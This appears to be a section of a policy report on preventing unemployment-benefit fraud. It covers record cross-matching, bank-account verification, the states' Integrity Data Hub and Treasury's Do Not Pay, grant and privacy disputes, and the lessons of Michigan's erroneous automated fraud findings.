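The ability to forge a state's signature would do more harm than a poor image detector. Anyone who could forge the signature, or who stole the state's private key, could create a mobile license for any resident on any number of phones, and the signature check would accept all of them.

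States could replace mobile licenses remotely once wallets and agencies supported a new algorithm. Passports would take longer, since a chip in an adult US passport may stay in use for ten years. An agency should ask its provider how quickly it can stop accepting an algorithm or a state's key, and what claimants would use in the meantime. If the signatures failed and the only fallback were a photograph and a selfie, the agency would be relying on images again.

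## Cross-matching records and controlling payments

Besides a face or a voice, every claim contains a Social Security number, a former employer and a bank account. A state can cross-match these with other records, and it controls when and where it sends the money, and image generators don't help a thief get past either control.

### Comparing the claim with other records

Suppose Teresa Baca, or someone posing as her, has passed the identity check. Before paying, the state can compare the claim with death records, prison rolls, claims in other states and employers' reports.

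Death and prison records address only a small part of the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026) breaks down the overpayments that federal agencies reported for fiscal year 2024 by the type of data involved. Death data accounted for $1.5 billion and incarceration data for $326 million, compared with $31.6 billion for identity and $68.9 billion for employment.

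If Baca's Social Security number also appears on claims in two other states, the shared system flags the claim and alerts those states, as Route Fifty's *Data matching flags suspicious unemployment claims* (2021) explains.

Employers report each worker's wages to the state every quarter, and the last employer can say why the worker left. The emergency program for the self-employed lacked this safeguard. If Baca still works for her employer when the state asks about her supposed layoff, the employer can object.

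The employer's answer doesn't help when a thief impersonates someone who has just lost a job and has not yet applied for benefits, because the employer will confirm the layoff. If the thief files only once, the other comparisons will find nothing either.

Criminals can also corrupt the wage records by registering a business that doesn't exist and reporting wages for its supposed workers. To catch this, the National Association of State Workforce Agencies (NASWA, 2026) offers to compare states' new employer registrations with fraud alerts and known fictitious employers.

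### Following the money

A thief who passes every comparison still has to collect the money. The Treasury offers states a service that confirms whether a bank account is open and who owns it, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Turning Trusted Data into Confident Decisions*. If the state uses it, a thief would need an account in Baca's name to collect Baca's benefits, and so would have to get past a bank's identity check as well. This makes theft harder, but banks that open accounts online face the same forged pictures. Some honest claimants will also fail the account check, such as a worker who uses a spouse's account.

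Account checks do not cover benefits that states pay on prepaid debit cards, but the government may be able to recover unspent money. In February 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general, Anthony D'Esposito, reported that financial institutions and states still held $912 million in unemployment money, at least $720 million of it on prepaid cards. About $715 million was potentially fraudulent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Labor Watchdog Finds $912 Million in Unpaid Unemployment Funds* (2026). Recovering that $715 million would add about 60% to the $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments that states had recovered by spring 2023.

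Counting how many claims share a bank account or device works against fraud rings. If 40 claims pay into one account, the state has good reason to stop them without deciding whether any of the 40 faces is real. Two claims on one account may come from a married couple, and many honest people may file from one library computer, so the state's response should depend on the number of claims. NASWA's lists of suspicious email domains and bank routing numbers need more caution, because a routing number identifies a bank and a flag on it also covers the bank's honest customers.

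A thief can also take over a claim that Baca filed herself and change the bank details. The state can then check who owns the new account, notify Baca at the phone number or address it already had, and briefly hold the next payment. In *Announcing the Addition of New Do Not Pay (DNP) Data Sources* (2025), the U.S. Department of Labor asked states to submit claims for matching at least daily, and whenever important details, such as the bank account, change.

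Holding a payment gives evidence of fraud time to arrive, such as an employer's objection or a call from the victim, but doesn't detect fraud by itself. The Social Security Administration found almost no fraud when it held all phone claims for three days, and the hold delayed everyone. Holding only payments with a warning sign or a recent change of account would delay far fewer people.

| Control | Pandemic-era fraud it would catch | What it would miss |
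|---|---|---|
| Death records | Claims on dead people's numbers | Living victims and unrecorded deaths |
| Federal prison rolls | Claims by federal prisoners or on their numbers | Everyone else, including inmates of local jails |
| Claims in other states | Repeated use of one number | A number used once |
| Employers' reports | Impersonation of people who still have jobs, and hidden wages | Victims who really lost their jobs, and self-employed people |
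| Bank-account ownership | Benefits sent to a stranger's account | Accounts opened in the victim's name, and prepaid cards |
| Claims sharing an account or device | Rings that file in bulk | One thief with one claim |
| Checks on changed bank details | Takeover of an existing claim | A new claim that names the thief's account from the start |
| Short hold | Fraud that other evidence exposes within days | Fraud that nobody notices until later |

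### The states' Integrity Data Hub

No single state has all of these records. NASWA runs the Integrity Data Hub, which compares claims from different states with one another and with details from earlier suspicious claims. Investigators who discover a scheme can also use it to alert other states.

In March 2020, 34 states had signed up for the hub and 21 were checking claims against its list of suspicious details, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. By March 2026, 52 of the 53 state and territorial agencies used the hub, the department's Office of Inspector General found in its prisoner audit.

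Participation is voluntary, so that count includes agencies that use the hub very little. A consulting firm studying the hub for the Labor Department reported in March 2024 that states used it inconsistently and many submitted only initial claims, not the later ones that keep payments going. The firm also warned that the hub loses its value when states, especially large ones, withhold their data. If a large state withholds its data, a thief who claims both there and in New Mexico will appear in the hub only once.

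Nobody knows how much fraud the hub finds. It flagged claims for having matching details in several states 1,232,628 times between March and October 2020, but states don't have to report what their investigations concluded. The department judged the hub by the number of claims submitted and flagged. In the audit of claims in several states, the Labor Department Office of Inspector General said its own data analysis had identified potentially improper claims better than the hub. In 2022 it had recommended that the department collect the outcomes of investigations, which would show how often each kind of flag is wrong, but the department had not carried out the recommendation as of June 2025.

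### The Treasury's Do Not Pay system

Federal agencies must check payments through Do Not Pay, a Treasury service that searches several databases for signs that a recipient may be ineligible. States can use it for free. Unemployment agencies can reach it through the hub, which began offering Do Not Pay's data in July 2024 and has since added bank-account verification. By March 2026, 52 agencies had joined that arrangement. Some of the newer services require a state to sign amendments to its agreement, so you can't tell which checks a state runs just because it has joined.

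GAO's *Federal Data* (2026) counted more than 100 federal data sources that agencies can use to check eligibility, but Do Not Pay included only 28 of them in September 2025. The White House budget office wrote in August 2025 that the system "has failed as a tool for comprehensive screening".

The Congressional Research Service reports that agencies attributed $765.8 billion in overpayments from fiscal years 2021 through 2024 to problems with access to data, and about 73% of that to not checking data they could already access. The split is rough because agencies classify their own mistakes, but it suggests that connecting agencies to more databases would do little good unless they routinely check those databases when paying claims.

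Matching payments against death records has been the system's clearest success. Treasury gained temporary access to Social Security's full death file in December 2023, and MeriTalk reports a net benefit of nearly $109 million in the first year. Congress made the access permanent in February 2026, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *With Rising Concerns Over Fraud, Taxpayer Protection Legislation to Halt Improper Payments* (2026). The law also requires "clear and convincing evidence" before Social Security records a death in the shared data, according to PolicyRisk's *Ending Improper Payments to Deceased People Act*. That standard matters because a living person wrongly listed as dead could lose several benefits at once.

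In December 2025, 26 agencies still could not check Social Security's prisoner records. Of these, 16 were seeking access and 10 had not applied. Washington State stopped seeking access because officials considered identity theft a higher priority, although thieves also use prisoners' stolen Social Security numbers. The Labor Department is exploring whether the hub could get prisoner data from the Bureau of Prisons instead.

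### Who pays for the connections

A state pays much of the cost of connecting its computers, but other states share the benefit when its data expose duplicate claims. During the pandemic, the federal government also paid for the emergency benefits. States therefore have too little financial reason to build these systems alone, which is the best argument for federal grants.

Old computer systems make matching records harder. In the prisoner audit, several states blamed limited systems and too few technical staff for their delays. Replacing a system can also cause delays, because Social Security requires a new security assessment afterward. Some states stopped pursuing the prison match while they modernized. North Dakota, which was replacing its system, was still not connected in December 2025, 1,062 days after it applied.

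Congress set aside $2 billion in 2021 to improve unemployment systems and halved that amount in 2023. The Labor Department awarded more than $780 million of the money, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Funding Cuts to Unemployment System* (2026). On May 22, 2025, the department canceled the remaining grants because they no longer matched its priorities.

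Fourteen states sued the U.S. in October 2026 over more than $45 million, according to *Wisconsin, 13 other states sue U.S. after Trump administration kills jobless* (Gunn, 2026). Wisconsin says losing $29 million interrupted its work on fraud detection, identity authentication and a secure website for employers. The state canceled a vendor's contract before the vendor could deliver the final product.

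In a different case, Massachusetts federal judge Indira Talwani ruled that similar wording in federal grant regulations did not give agencies nearly unlimited power to cancel grants, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes and Coalition Win Ruling Protecting Billions*. That should help the 14 states, but they are suing for breach of contract in another court, which may rule differently.

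It is also unclear how much the earlier spending achieved. Miller (2026) reports in *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025* that the department's inspector general is examining $204 million spent on modernizing state systems. Still, the disputed $45 million is less than 1% of the $5.6 billion in improper unemployment payments that Miller reports for fiscal year 2025. That total includes honest errors, but the grants would pay for themselves by preventing a small share of it.

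### The dispute over pooling records

The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies share information that identifies people. In March 2025, President Donald Trump signed two executive orders to increase this sharing. Executive Order 14249 directed agencies to complete the steps the act requires so they could send payees' details to Do Not Pay. The other order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, called for the labor secretary to have "unfettered access" to unemployment data and payment records, as far as the law allows.

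The second order goes much further. Officials can use Do Not Pay to check specific facts about a particular payee, such as whether the person is listed as dead. A federal copy of every state's claims would also let them search for things unrelated to benefits, including a claimant's immigration status or current address. Supporters can reply that the inspector general found the $29 billion in suspicious multistate payments by searching many states' claims together.

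The most direct conflict has been over food assistance records. In October 2025 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the Agriculture Department from withholding money from a group of states that refused to hand over recipients' records. Law360's *Feds Sue Mich., Other States For Not Sharing SNAP Records* reports that the Justice Department has since asked courts to order Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania to provide such records, arguing that the data would help uncover billions of dollars in overpayments and fraud. Different laws cover unemployment records, so a ruling on food assistance would not settle what the Labor Department may demand.

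The department also probably couldn't use the data well. Its officials told auditors that they had no reason to collect the results of states' investigations of individual claimants and no capacity to analyze them. When the inspector general urged the department in 2023 to analyze claims itself, the department replied that it lacked the money and that doing so would duplicate the hub's work. The inspector general's office has the data and the skills, but it can't run the program's routine fraud checks and also audit them independently.

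Extending the hub to all claims in every state would achieve much of the purpose while exposing less personal data. The hub still holds a great deal of it, but could flag matching claims to a state without giving federal officials everyone's records.

### Michigan's automated accusations

The strongest warning against relying on matches comes from Michigan. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), software that compared claimants' statements with employers' reports. When they disagreed, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer in time or the answer was unsatisfactory, the software could issue a fraud finding without any employee reviewing the case.

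The software created some of the discrepancies itself, because it could spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly across all 13 weeks. Suppose Baca had earned $1,300 a week for five weeks before a layoff and then claimed benefits for the other eight. The software would count her $6,500 as $500 in every week, including the weeks when she had truthfully reported no work.

The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it seized tax refunds and part of people's wages. It later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the software had made by itself and concluded that 93% were wrong. Of about 31,000 other findings in which employees had played some part, 44% were wrong.

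Michigan stopped the fully automated findings in 2015. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by workers who said it had taken their property without a fair hearing.

Many of the mismatches were real, so the 93% doesn't mean that record comparisons are usually wrong. The software treated a mismatch and a missing reply as proof of intent to deceive, but people misreport wages by accident, employers make mistakes, and a person who never saw a questionnaire can't answer it. The 44% shows that adding an employee is not enough if that person mostly approves what the software suggests. A reviewer needs the claimant's side and the authority to reject the match.

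At an hour each, investigating the hub's 1.2 million flags from 2020 would have taken about 685 full-time employees a year. Illinois told the auditors that staff shortages and the need to review the hub's data by hand had delayed its fraud reporting. States could reduce the load by measuring which flags are usually correct and investigating those first.

A correct finding of fraud can still harm the victim. If an impostor has collected money using Baca's number, recording the debt under that number could block her own claim. Connecticut, Florida, Iowa and New York told the auditors that they did not record such overpayments, partly to protect victims. Alabama and Texas move the impostor's claim to a separate record, which protects the victim and keeps the fraud in the statistics.

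### Paying a small sum first

Recovering money after a fraud is difficult and expensive, so auditors prefer to prevent fraudulent payments. But a worker who has lost a paycheck may not be able to wait while a state investigates a flag that is probably mistaken. The state could pay a small sum first, continue its checks, and release the rest when they are complete.

In the earlier example of a million applications, automated checks at first refused about 146,000 honest claimants and 49,650 thieves. If the state paid each of them the average California benefit for one week, $330, honest claimants would promptly receive about $48 million and thieves would take about $16 million. The thieves' share is large, but each false claim would cost the state $330 instead of up to $8,580.

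If the first payment required no successful identity check, a criminal ring could file far more claims just to collect it. Ten times as many false claims would cost about $164 million, more than three times what the honest claimants would receive. The state would therefore need to complete the quick comparisons first, confirm that the bank account belongs to the claimant, allow one such payment per Social Security number, and suspend the offer if claims surged.

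A thief with a bank account in a victim's name could still collect one payment for each such account. Some honest people, including those without a bank account, would have to verify their identity in person before receiving anything. States would also need to settle with the Labor Department whether they may lawfully pay before deciding that a claimant is eligible. Federal law requires states to pay unemployment benefits in full when due, so they could not use a small first payment to justify delaying the rest.
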